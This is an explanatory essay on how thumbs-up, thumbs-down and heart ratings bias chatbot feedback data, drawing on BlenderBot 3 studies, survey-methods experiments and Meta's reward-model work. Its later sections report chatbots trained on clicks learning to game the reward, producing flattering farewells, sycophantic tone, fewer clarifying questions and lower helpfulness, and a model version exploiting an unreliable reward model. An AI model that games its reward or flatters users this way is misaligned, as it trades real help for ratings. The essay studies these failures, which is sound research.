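Users rated bad messages about twice as often as good ones. A bad message was about 4.8 times as likely as a good one to get a thumbs-down, but a good message was only about 1.9 times as likely as a bad one to get a thumbs-up. Even so, 49% of the thumbs-downs went to messages that the crowdworkers considered good, because the bot produced between four and five good messages for every bad one.

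Selective rating explains only part of the gap between the crowdworkers' verdicts and the users' clicks. In this calculation, 82% of all messages were good, but only 68% of rated messages were, because users rated bad ones more often. If users had agreed with the crowdworkers, the positivity rate would have been 68%. It was 48%, mainly because users gave a thumbs-down to more than a third of the good messages they rated.

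The crowdworkers' verdicts can differ from users' own satisfaction, because a crowdworker might accept a sensible reply that bored the person who received it. But the direction of the skew doesn't depend much on how well the crowdworkers guessed. Users gave slightly more thumbs-downs than thumbs-ups, so if they clicked honestly and liked more than 48% of the messages, those who disliked a message must have rated it more often than those who liked it. The size of the skew does depend on how many messages users liked. If they liked 82%, dissatisfied users were about five times as likely to click as satisfied ones, and if they liked 60%, about 1.6 times as likely.

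The published counts are also inconsistent. The figures in the table add up to 107,136 clicks, while the paper's overall percentages imply about 123,000, with slightly more thumbs-ups than thumbs-downs. Using the higher count raises the threshold from 48% to 51%, which doesn't change the conclusion unless the additional clicks were very different from the rest.

BlenderBot's users therefore complained too often for their clicks to represent their opinions, even though complaining took more effort than praising. On eBay, mildly dissatisfied users almost always stayed silent, so the ratings skewed positive. BlenderBot's website may have encouraged complaints with a banner telling users that the bot had problems and that their feedback could help improve it. The bot also replied to complaints by trying to get the conversation back on track, which may have encouraged more of them. Xu and colleagues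 had no version of the website without the list of reasons, so we can't tell from their data how many more complaints users would have made if a thumbs-down had also taken a single click. A form may well deter some unhappy users, but the remaining ratings could still be too positive or too negative, depending on how strongly dissatisfaction moves people to click. Developers have to measure that for each product.

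The list of reasons did make the thumbs-downs more useful. Crowdworkers disagreed with users least often about messages marked "off topic", judging 38% of them good, compared with 53% of those marked "nonsensical" and 71% of those marked "other". A developer could treat an "off topic" click as fairly strong evidence of a fault and largely disregard "other". Developers couldn't sort thumbs-ups this way, because BlenderBot didn't ask users what they had liked.

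### What a reward model learned from the clicks

Xu and colleagues used these clicks to train reward models that labelled messages good or bad. They then tested the models on messages that all three crowdworkers had agreed about.

| Training data | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Users' clicks | 80.7% |
| Users' clicks, without unreliable users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' annotations | 88.8% |
| Annotations and clicks, without unreliable users | 89.2% |

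The crowdworkers rated about 69% of the messages they judged as good, so a model that labelled every message good would probably have scored around 70%. The clicks thus contained real information, but much less than the annotations. A model trained on 23,000 annotations was right eight percentage points more often than one trained on about 94,000 clicks. Adding the clicks to the annotations improved the result by only 0.4 points.

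The test favoured the annotations, because crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the correct answers. A test of how well each model predicted what users liked might have given a different result. The clicks may also have scored lower because nearly half of them were thumbs-downs, so a model trained on them would predict far more bad messages than the crowdworkers found.

To remove unreliable users, the team compared each user's clicks with the predictions of a model trained on other clicks, and discarded the user's ratings if too many disagreed. This check can catch people who click at random or try to sabotage the bot, but it can't correct a habit that most users share, such as skipping the thumbs-up when an answer is merely fine. It may also discard ratings from honest people with unusual tastes.

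The clicks improved the bot more when a reward model used them to label messages that users hadn't rated. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of BlenderBot to imitate messages with a thumbs-up and avoid messages with a thumbs-down. When they used only the messages that users had rated, their best reward model classed 85.1% of the new bot's replies as good, up from 83.3%, but the replies overlapped less with ones that experts had chosen. When they first trained a reward model on the clicks and used it to label all of the old bot's messages, the share classed as good rose to 89.5% and the overlap with the experts' replies improved slightly. Using their best reward model to label the messages raised the share to 90.4%, although the same model then both labelled the training data and scored the replies.

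The team retrained the full-sized bot with a similar method and called it BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers considered 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Users' ratings also improved in a smaller trial of 957 conversations, with thumbs-ups rising from 2.12% to 3.47% of messages and thumbs-downs falling from 1.63% to 1.40%. But the rate of thumbs-downs fell by only 14%, while the share of replies that crowdworkers considered bad fell by more than 60%. The earlier clicking rates would predict roughly this difference. If users give a thumbs-down to 5.8% of bad messages and 1.2% of good ones, a bot with 5.6% bad messages will get a thumbs-down on about 1.5% of its messages, and most of those will be good, so the thumbs-down rate becomes a poorer measure of the remaining mistakes as a chatbot improves.

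The reasons users gave were even less reliable. Users marked 0.52% of the new bot's messages as nonsensical, compared with 0.38% of the old bot's, while crowdworkers found that nonsensical replies had fallen by almost half. These percentages come from few clicks, so chance may explain the disagreement.

### Clicks by task and stage of conversation

How often people rate answers also depends on what they are doing. Xu and colleagues separated out the conversations in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages, often because the user was abusive or trying to provoke the bot. Users in these conversations gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to 1.6%, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% in ordinary conversations. A model trained on all the clicks would therefore learn relatively little from the exchanges in which the bot was most likely to say something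 harmful.

Programmers at Google clicked even less often, but many of them expressed an opinion in what they typed next. Nam and colleagues took about 36,000 prompts from 372 developers and had a language model classify the tone of every prompt that followed a reply. About 7% of all prompts were negative and 1% were positive. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with the model 75% of the time. Negative prompts were probably more common because complaining about faulty code may get a programmer better code, while saying thank you doesn't. Clicks may not have the same imbalance, since a thumbs-down doesn't fix the code.

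Conversations with complaints also tend to be longer. At Google, conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined written reactions in two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat, and found that negative feedback was common in later turns and positive feedback was rare. Reactions were concentrated in later turns in LMSYS but spread more evenly in WildChat. If clicks follow a similar pattern, the rated answers will include too many from late in difficult conversations and too few quick successes. But both studies looked at what people wrote, and someone who has just typed "that's wrong, try again" may see no need to press a button as well.

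Data from BlenderBot's American users and Google's developers can't show whether people in different countries click differently. Such differences would matter for an assistant trained on feedback from all over the world. If unhappy speakers of one language were more willing than others to press the thumbs-down, the model could learn to treat answers in that language as worse.

The mix of people who click can also change over time, which makes trends in rated chats hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, values or decisions seemed to become more common among rated chats between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude, the way people used it, or the kind of person who clicks may have changed, and the ratings don't show which. To estimate how common such conversations were in ordinary use,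 the team used a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from a single week instead of the rated chats.

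## How a follow-up question changes the rating before it

Survey researchers have used questionnaires to run the comparison that was missing for BlenderBot 3. They randomly assign people to versions in which the same answer either does or doesn't immediately lead to extra questions, then count how often people give that answer in each version.

Their experiments use *filter questions*, which determine who gets the questions that follow. For example, an interviewer first asks whether someone has ever had a part-time job, and asks about hours and industry only if the answer is yes. Without a filter, people get questions that don't apply to them, which can cause confusion. Olson, Watanabe and Smyth (2018), in *A Comparison of Full and Quasi Filters for Autobiographical Questions*, mailed two versions of a questionnaire to 6,000 US addresses and got 1,002 back. In the part about dependents, 5%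 of people made a mistake when a yes-or-no question came first, compared with 31% when they had to enter a zero for every age group in which they had no dependents.

Researchers can arrange filters in two ways. In the *interleafed* format, the follow-ups come immediately after each yes. In the *grouped* format, people answer all the filters first and get the follow-ups later. This example is adapted from Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*:

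| Interleafed | Grouped |
|---|---|
| Have you ever had a full-time job? | Have you ever had a full-time job? |
| If yes: when, how many hours, which industry? | Have you ever had a part-time job? |
| Have you ever had a part-time job? | Have you ever been self-employed? |
| If yes: when, how many hours, which industry? | For each yes: when, how many hours, which industry? |

Someone answering the interleafed version learns after the first yes that a yes leads to three more questions, and can finish sooner by saying no from then on. In the grouped version, people answer every filter question before they learn this. *Motivated underreporting* means giving the answer that avoids further questions, whether or not it is true. Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman, in a chapter of Engel's *Survey Measurements* (2015), distinguish this wish to save time from embarrassment about things like drug use, the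 more familiar reason for false answers.

A form that opens after a thumbs-down can act as a filter on ratings. The user clicks to report that something was wrong with the answer, and the company immediately asks what it was.

### Are the missing yeses true?

Early experiments on mental health found that people said yes less often to the later filter questions in the interleafed format, but they may have been avoiding a painful subject rather than a long interview. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, therefore used mostly harmless topics and made some follow-ups harder than others. The format still generally made a difference, and the gap between formats grew as people worked through more filter questions. The gap was also larger when the follow-ups were more difficult, as one would expect if people were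 learning that a yes led to more questions and avoiding it.

The difference could also come from acquiescence, some people's tendency to say yes to any yes-or-no question. If a run of filter questions encourages this tendency, the grouped format produces too many yeses, and the interleafed answers could be the accurate ones. Counting yeses can't settle which format is more accurate.

Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, compared people's answers in a telephone survey with administrative records. People who deny things to avoid follow-up questions (motivated underreporting) would leave out jobs or income that appear in the records, while people who agree out of habit (acquiescence) would claim things that don't appear there. The team found strong support for motivated underreporting and less for acquiescence, but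 also that underreporting doesn't always occur.

The 2011 experiment also checked some answers, and among those the grouped format was no more accurate. That format also left more of the follow-up questions unanswered. So there is strong evidence that people say yes less often when a yes brings immediate questions, but the evidence that their extra noes are false depends heavily on the 2014 telephone survey.

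Bach and colleagues brought together that survey, from Germany, and three other sets of answers. Members of a Dutch web panel answered questions about recent purchases in two consecutive months, and American respondents talked to an interviewer in person about sport, clothes and television.

| Survey | People | Filters | Yes, grouped | Yes, interleafed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch web panel, April 2012 | 3,767 | 13 | 42.9% | 36.6% |
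| Dutch web panel, May 2012 | 3,601 | 13 | 43.3% | 35.6% |
| US, face to face, 2013 | 304 | 16 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Germany, telephone, 2011 | 1,200 | 18 | 42.4% | 37.9% |

People in the interleafed format gave between 7% and 18% fewer yeses than people in the grouped format. The gap is about one yes per person, or half a yes in the American survey, where it could be due to chance (p = 0.066). Bach and colleagues suggest that people may answer more honestly with an interviewer in front of them. The row labels in the paper's table appear to be swapped, since its text and regressions both put the interleafed figures lower.

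### Who avoids the questions, and when

If only reluctant participants did this, a developer could discount their ratings. To test this, Bach and colleagues used background data and the history of contact attempts to estimate how likely each person had been to take part, then compared the least likely quarter of participants with the most likely quarter. The effect of the format differed between these groups by less than two percentage points in all four datasets, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The American sample was too small to reveal much, but the Dutch and German results give little reason to think that reluctant people are mainly responsible.

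Experience doesn't seem to make the problem worse from one survey to the next. Bach and Eckman (2018), in *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, analysed the two Dutch rounds and found no support for answers to filters getting worse over time. *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of her research, describes a similar result from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. Among more than 10,000 people who took part four times, the quality of the answers didn't decline, and if anything it improved. People may forget the layout between rounds, or they may learn all they need to during the first interview. In a separate analysis of the same survey, Eckman estimated that households already underreported their purchases by about five percentage points in the first round.

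Smartphones make surveys more tiresome because screens are small and pages can load slowly. Phone users still said yes to the filters as often as other people did, although Eckman and three colleagues had expected them to avoid more follow-ups. Their follow-up answers were of lower quality, however, especially in the grouped format. If the same happens with assistants, phone users would give about as many thumbs-downs as laptop users but less useful reasons.

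People also have to notice that an answer brings extra questions before they can avoid them. In telephone and web experiments reported in *The salience of survey burden and its effect on response behavior to skip questions*, Kreuter, Eckman and Tourangeau (2019) varied how noticeable this burden was. When follow-ups that no longer applied turned grey on the page, people could see which questions they had avoided by answering no, and they said yes less often. When the researchers varied the follow-ups slightly to make them feel less repetitive, people said yes more often. A feedback form that looks identical every time may therefore put people off more than one whose questions change with the answer, although nobody in these experiments was rating anything.

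### From the questionnaire to the thumbs-down

Suppose an assistant opens a form only after a thumbs-down. The first time a new user dislikes an answer, they don't know about the form, so it can't influence which button they press, only what they do next. They then learn that a thumbs-up takes one tap and a thumbs-down takes one tap plus a form to complete or close. When the assistant later tells them unhelpfully that cooked rice keeps "for a while", they know about the extra step before they decide whether to give a thumbs-down.

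Users may give no feedback. They may click the thumbs-up, perhaps because they want to leave some rating and the answer wasn't terrible. Or they may click the thumbs-down, then either pick the closest reason or leave the form unfinished.

These choices damage the data in different ways. In an invented example, a good answer would normally get 160 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs, and a poor answer would get the reverse, but a quarter of the people who would have clicked thumbs-down do something else. The arithmetic holds generally.

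| What a quarter of the dissatisfied raters do | Positivity rate, good answer | Positivity rate, poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate as before | 80% | 20% |
| Stay silent | 84% | 25% |
| Click thumbs-up | 85% | 40% |
| Click thumbs-down and give a careless reason | 80% | 20% |
| Close the form, if the product keeps the click | 80% | 20% |
| Close the form, if the product discards the click | 84% | 25% |

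When some dissatisfied readers skip the rating, the log-odds of a thumbs-up rise by 0.29 for both answers. When they click thumbs-up instead, the log-odds rise by 0.35 for the good answer and 0.98 for the poor one, because the poor answer has more dissatisfied readers. Reasons chosen carelessly don't change the share of positive ratings, but they may lead engineers to work on the wrong fault. People who give up on the assistant also stop rating it, so the remaining ratings may look more favourable even if the answers haven't improved.

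The survey experiments are better evidence that follow-up questions lead users to skip rating than that they lead users to give false thumbs-ups. Telephone respondents are expected to say yes or no, so a false no is the easiest way to avoid the follow-up. An assistant's users can carry on typing without rating, whereas a false thumbs-up takes a click and gains them nothing. A false thumbs-up becomes more tempting if the product keeps asking for a rating, or if the user has already opened a compulsory form and can escape it by switching to thumbs-up, as SAP's general design allows.

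Other differences from surveys should weaken the effect. Where the questions are optional, as in Gemini, users can skip them with almost no effort. Survey participants also answer a dozen or more filter questions in one sitting, while many users rate so rarely that they may forget the form by their next complaint. But frequent raters have the most opportunity to learn to expect the form, and they also supply the most clicks.

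Some users want to explain what went wrong, as many BlenderBot users may have, so a text box gives them a reason to press the button. Few people are as eager to answer a follow-up question about the industry in which they last worked part-time.

If a form deterred complaints at the rates in these surveys, the effect would be modest. If 7% to 18% of the users who would have given a thumbs-down gave no rating instead, the good answer's positivity rate would rise from 80% to between 81% and 83%. A long compulsory form could skew the rate more, and an optional one that disappears by itself could skew it less.

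### Annotators who had to correct the AI

Labelling data for machine learning is somewhat like rating an assistant. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that labelling is much like answering a web survey, because both involve a series of prompts with fixed answers, and that labellers are likely to take some of the same shortcuts as survey respondents. One of their examples is pre-labelling, in which the software suggests a label and asks whether it is correct. The labeller can move on after accepting the suggestion, but has to supply the right label after rejecting it.

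A rating task can also require more work for some labels than for others. In *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020), 87 computer science students judged how well passages answered a question. To mark a passage as a partial or perfect answer, they also had to select the relevant text, and those two labels took longer. Nobody tested whether the extra work made the students more inclined to call a passage irrelevant.

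Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Some randomly selected participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it.

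People who had to supply the right value rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, which Beck and colleagues call a weak tendency. Yet they were slightly more accurate overall (68% versus 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures. After adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they took, the researchers still found fewer rejections but no difference in accuracy.

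So the extra work discouraged mistaken objections along with justified ones. A form might do the same to thumbs-downs. Discouraging the mistaken ones would help in a product like BlenderBot, where about half of the thumbs-downs went to messages that crowdworkers considered good. Whether a form does more good than harm depends on how many answers are wrong. In Beck and colleagues' study, four of the seven tables used to measure performance came with a wrong figure. Most of an assistant's answers may be acceptable, which would leave more opportunities for mistaken complaints and fewer for justified ones.

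The experiment still differs from a feedback form. The participants were paid and had to judge every figure, so they couldn't stay silent. The box for the right value was on the screen from the beginning, so they didn't have to learn about it. Finding a number in a table also takes more thought than choosing "inaccurate" from a list. The participants judged only ten tables, and Beck and colleagues think the burden might have mattered more in a longer task.

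The team promised half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. Participants who had expressed favourable views of AI in an earlier survey accepted more of the wrong figures than sceptical participants did. If people who like AI are also more likely to use an assistant, its ratings may be too generous even without a form.

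### From the screen to the model

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether small changes in labels still matter after training, using 3,000 tweets and five screen designs. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to the designs and asked them to mark tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. One design put all the options on a single screen. The others asked about hate speech and offensive language on separate screens, in different orders.

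People using the single screen applied both labels least often, marking 51.6% of tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech. The highest figures from the other designs were 59.0% and 33.5%. Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each design and tested every model on labels from all the designs combined. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The models also disagreed about individual tweets. Since they were all trained on the same tweets, the differences came largely from the screens and the people who happened to use them.

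Effort may be part of the explanation. On the single screen, "neither" took one click, while marking a tweet as both hateful and offensive took two. On separate screens, a yes took the same effort as a no. But Kern and colleagues mention several possible explanations, and their experiment wasn't designed to separate them. None of their designs added a follow-up question to only one answer, so their results can't show how much a thumbs-down form would change a model. The results do show that a screen design can still affect a model after training, and that developers can't detect the effect by checking the model against labels from the same screen. Models did no better on labels from the design they were trained on than on labels from the others.

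### When a low rating feels expensive

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. After each job, the employer could rate the worker from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% at the start of the data to 85% at the end.

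Ratings may have risen because workers improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments to see whether employers had lowered their standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Using a model that predicted stars from the wording of early comments, the team estimated that more than half of the rise over six years was inflation.

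The website also asked employers for private feedback and told them workers wouldn't see it. About 15% said they probably or definitely wouldn't hire the worker again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who definitely wouldn't rehire the worker, 28.4% still gave four stars or more. Almost nobody criticised a worker in public after praising them in private.

After ten months, the website began publishing averages of the private scores, combined in batches so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores started to rise immediately, though the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers were still mostly anonymous, so fear of an angry worker can't easily explain the rise. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to harm the workers' prospects. As low scores became rarer, each one did more harm, which made employers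 even less willing to give them.

This spiral probably doesn't apply to AI assistants, because few people worry about an assistant's next job. It may apply more to ride-hailing, where a driver's income can depend on the score. Filippas and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much reflects good driving and how much reflects reluctance to hurt a driver's income.

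People who are reluctant to give a low rating don't always stay silent. Employers on the marketplace could skip the rating, yet many dissatisfied ones gave a good score instead. The website strongly encouraged employers to leave feedback, and 82% did. An assistant that repeatedly asks "Was this helpful?" also presses users to respond, so it may collect more false thumbs-ups than one that leaves two small icons under the answer.

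### Explaining a judgement

A follow-up form may affect ratings even if nobody tries to avoid it, because having to give a reason can make people reconsider. Some researchers ask for reasons with this in mind. For *Did they answer?* (2021), 68 annotators labelled question-and-response exchanges from hearings, and the researchers had them explain their choices in their own words to get better labels. The annotators had first passed a qualifying task that also used explanations, so the quality of their work can't be credited to the explanations alone.

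Thinking more about an assistant's answer can make a user's rating more or less accurate. A user who has to say what was wrong with the answer about rice may realise that it was correct but disappointing, and withdraw the complaint. Another may look for a fault to justify their irritation and settle on one that didn't cause it. Because the form appears after the click, reconsidering can change the current rating only if the product lets the user revise or abandon it, as Joule does with a thumbs-down.

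## What a positive click without a reason teaches a model

When a thumbs-up opens no form, the developer learns that someone liked an answer but not what they liked about it. The reward model receives the conversation and a label of 1, and training raises its scores for features that tend to appear in answers labeled 1, even if those features aren't what people liked.

### One click, many explanations

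Suppose a set of rated answers contains only two kinds, correct answers in a warm tone and wrong answers in a curt one, and users mostly like the first kind. Let $c$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise, let $w$ be 1 if it is warm and 0 otherwise, and suppose the reward model computes

$$u = k + \alpha c + \beta w$$

In this data $c$ always equals $w$, so the clicks determine only the sum $\alpha + \beta$. If the best sum is 2, a model that gives two points for correctness and none for warmth fits exactly as well as one that does the reverse. More clicks on the same kinds of answer don't help distinguish the two models. If the assistant later writes a warm answer that wrongly says cooked rice keeps for ten days, the model that rewards only warmth gives it two points, and reinforcement learning then makes such answers more likely.

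In real data, some correct answers are curt and some warm ones are wrong. But a reward model can only reward what it can detect. It can detect warmth from the wording, but it needs some knowledge of food safety to recognise that ten days is too long. A user who ticked "friendly" or "accurate" would supply part of the missing information. A thumbs-down without a reason is just as ambiguous, but many products follow it with a question about what was wrong.

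*From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes shortcuts of this kind in a reward model for suggested queries, which an assistant offers users as possible next messages. The model favoured suggestions that began with a few verbs, such as "Make", "Use" and "Add". Swapping a favoured keyword for a close synonym could sharply lower the score, and some generic suggestions scored highly whatever the user had asked. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the model went wrong.

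A click on a single answer also lacks the comparison that paid annotators make. To test how much that matters by itself, Han and colleagues took a public set of answer pairs in which annotators had chosen the better one, threw away one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the remaining answer 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the amount of data grew. But every remaining answer had a label and had been selected at random, so the experiment shows that single labels can work well when raters don't choose what to rate. Users of an AI assistant do choose, and their reasons for rewarding an answer can have little to do with its quality.

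### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Han and colleagues then used the reward model described earlier to train Meta's assistant to earn more heart reactions. Hearted messages made up 10% of the reward model's training data, instead of the usual 0.1%. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time.

Han and colleagues read the hearted messages and found that most were encouraging, seemed to end a conversation pleasantly, or gave factual answers that users thought were correct. The reward model gave high scores to emotional, empathetic language and to farewells, but it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

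Three versions of the assistant differed only in how much weight the heart score received in training. Each was tested on live users with at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
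| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well established, but the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so the drop shows that annotators and users who give hearts reward different things, but it doesn't prove that users got worse help. Safety worsened slightly at both weights, but no more at the higher one.

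The heart model conflicted with safety partly because it sometimes gave refusals low scores even when refusing was right. People seldom put a heart on a refusal, and in this data a message without a heart gets a 0. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

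A model can learn the wrong reason for a click. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. The user may have been giving thanks for the earlier messages, but the heart was attached to the goodbye. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and the version with the higher heart score replied that it had been nice chatting. When users typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in message after message. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a question.

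But farewells can explain only a little of the 28% increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" had remained twice as likely to get one, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would account for about two percentage points. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that the team noticed throughout. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Message length hardly changed because the heart model's scores barely depended on it, which the team had checked beforehand.

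The reward model also became less reliable once Meta trained the assistant against it. It predicted increases in hearts of 18% and 33%, both higher than the increases in the live test, though the predictions came from a fixed set of prompts and aren't strictly comparable with the live results. The 0.95 correlation between predicted and live heart rates came from models that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, so it is little evidence of how well the score would rank models that had learned to exploit it.

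### Thumbs-ups on Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues ran into related problems with Meta's AI characters. They name four biases that make user-signal reward models easy to exploit.

In the first, *delayed feedback*, users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the concrete answer it leads to. Someone asks how long rice keeps, the assistant asks whether it is in the fridge or the freezer, and the user gives a thumbs-up only to the assistant's next message. The reward model learns to score long answers above useful questions. This fits the drop in questions from Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions, although the team linked that drop to farewells.

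*Ending bias* is the tendency to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differs between tasks, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. If, hypothetically, 90% of ratings were positive in one task and 60% in another, a reward model could predict many clicks just by recognising the task. Its scores would look accurate on new clicks but would be little help in judging which of two role-play replies was better.

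Earlier turns confound the rating of the latest reply. If the user has already written "this is great", the reward model can predict a thumbs-up from that message and give too little weight to the reply it is supposed to score.

The team doesn't publish measurements of any of the four, so their relative importance is unknown. Shortcuts also appear in models trained without clicks. The team's main reward model, which it trained on annotators' comparisons, gave lower scores in longer conversations. When the team selected difficult prompts by their low average scores, it got four times too many from role-play and romance.

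Some changes in style don't come from the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model imitated earlier messages in the conversation. The feedback buttons therefore don't explain every cheerful phrase. The comparison by Han and colleagues is stronger evidence that the buttons affect style, because their three versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

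#### The failure of version 12

Between July 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues tested a series of new models on the public. Most increased both engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they did when they used them). Version 12, from November 2024, left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

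Nie and colleagues attribute this to the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, not to thumbs data. That model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on prompts from public traffic, but in 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Training had pushed the chat model towards replies whose scores were unreliable. "User traffic" here describes the source of the conversations, which annotators then judged.

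The team later cites version 12 and the four biases to explain why it kept user-signal models out of reinforcement learning. It doesn't say that thumbs ratings contributed to version 12's reward, so that version's failure is at most indirect evidence against them. If training can exploit a reward model built on carefully selected comparisons, it can presumably exploit one built on noisier clicks.

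When ranking candidate replies, the team used predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation. Using these predictions only for ranking limits the damage because the chat model learns from a fixed set of chosen replies and can't keep adjusting its behaviour to raise the score. Ranking can still favour a flattering reply over a better one, but only if the candidates include a flattering reply.

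Nie and colleagues also set a limit for later models: their predicted win rate over their predecessors should stay below 65%. Their own results don't support such a sharp limit, since versions 11 and 14 reached 66.5% and 68.1% on public traffic and both substantially increased engagement. Version 12 differed from them in that its results on public and internal prompts disagreed.

### How much an explanation helps

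In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much a reason adds to a complaint. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult prompts, many of them about programming, maths or logic. Another model then made four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, using a different type of error for each: swapping cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition.

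The model that planted each error also wrote three short complaints about it, as an impatient user might. For a reversed condition in a program, the vaguest complaint might be "Nope", a more specific one "Check your if statement", and the most specific "You put < instead of >". A small model (Qwen3-8B) and a large one (Gemini 3 Flash) then revised the answers with or without a complaint, and a third model judged whether the error was gone.

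| What the revising model was told | Errors fixed, small model | Errors fixed, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Only to improve the answer | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| That something is wrong | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| What is wrong | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% | 95.6% |

As the complaints became more specific, the small model fixed about 10, 17 and 32 percentage points more errors, and the large one about 3, 6 and 9. The large model's gains look modest mainly because it had few errors to fix. The most specific complaint cut the remaining errors by 68% for the large model and 62% for the small one, while a bare "wrong" cut them by only a quarter and a fifth, respectively.

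Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the two vaguer complaints on smaller samples, and some figures differ between parts of the paper. For example, the main text lists the small model's starting point as 42.7%, and an appendix reports that the large model gained 9 points, not 6, from learning what was wrong. More specific complaints helped more whichever figures are used.

The three complaints roughly correspond to a thumbs-down without a reason, a reason picked from a list, and a written correction. But the experiment measured how well a model revises one answer when given the complaint, while training has to improve answers to other people's questions. Every planted error was also real, whereas users sometimes complain about good answers, as they often did on BlenderBot 3.

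The experiment has no equivalent for praise, since an answer the user likes doesn't need fixing. For a second test, on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected the feedback people had typed and removed the positive part. Complaints raised the share of problems fixed from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for the large one. These figures are less certain than the ones for planted errors, because a human annotator and the judging model agreed less on whether the problem had been fixed. The kappa for their agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints.

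### Is user feedback too noisy to train on?

The earlier *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using complaints from the LMSYS and WildChat collections. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer each question twice more, once from scratch and once with the original answer and the user's complaint included. They then used a reward model to compare the two new answers. When the reward model was given the complaint, the answer informed by it won only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. Without the complaint, those figures fell to 19% and 9%.

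Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each run. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, training on complaint-informed answers beat training on answers from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, it did worse in all four, and one model's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

They suggest that WildBench's questions contain clear instructions, and that a model trained to satisfy unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. Suppose someone asks how long rice keeps in the fridge and then complains that the answer didn't mention the freezer. A model trained to avoid this complaint would also mention freezers to people who had asked for one sentence about fridges.

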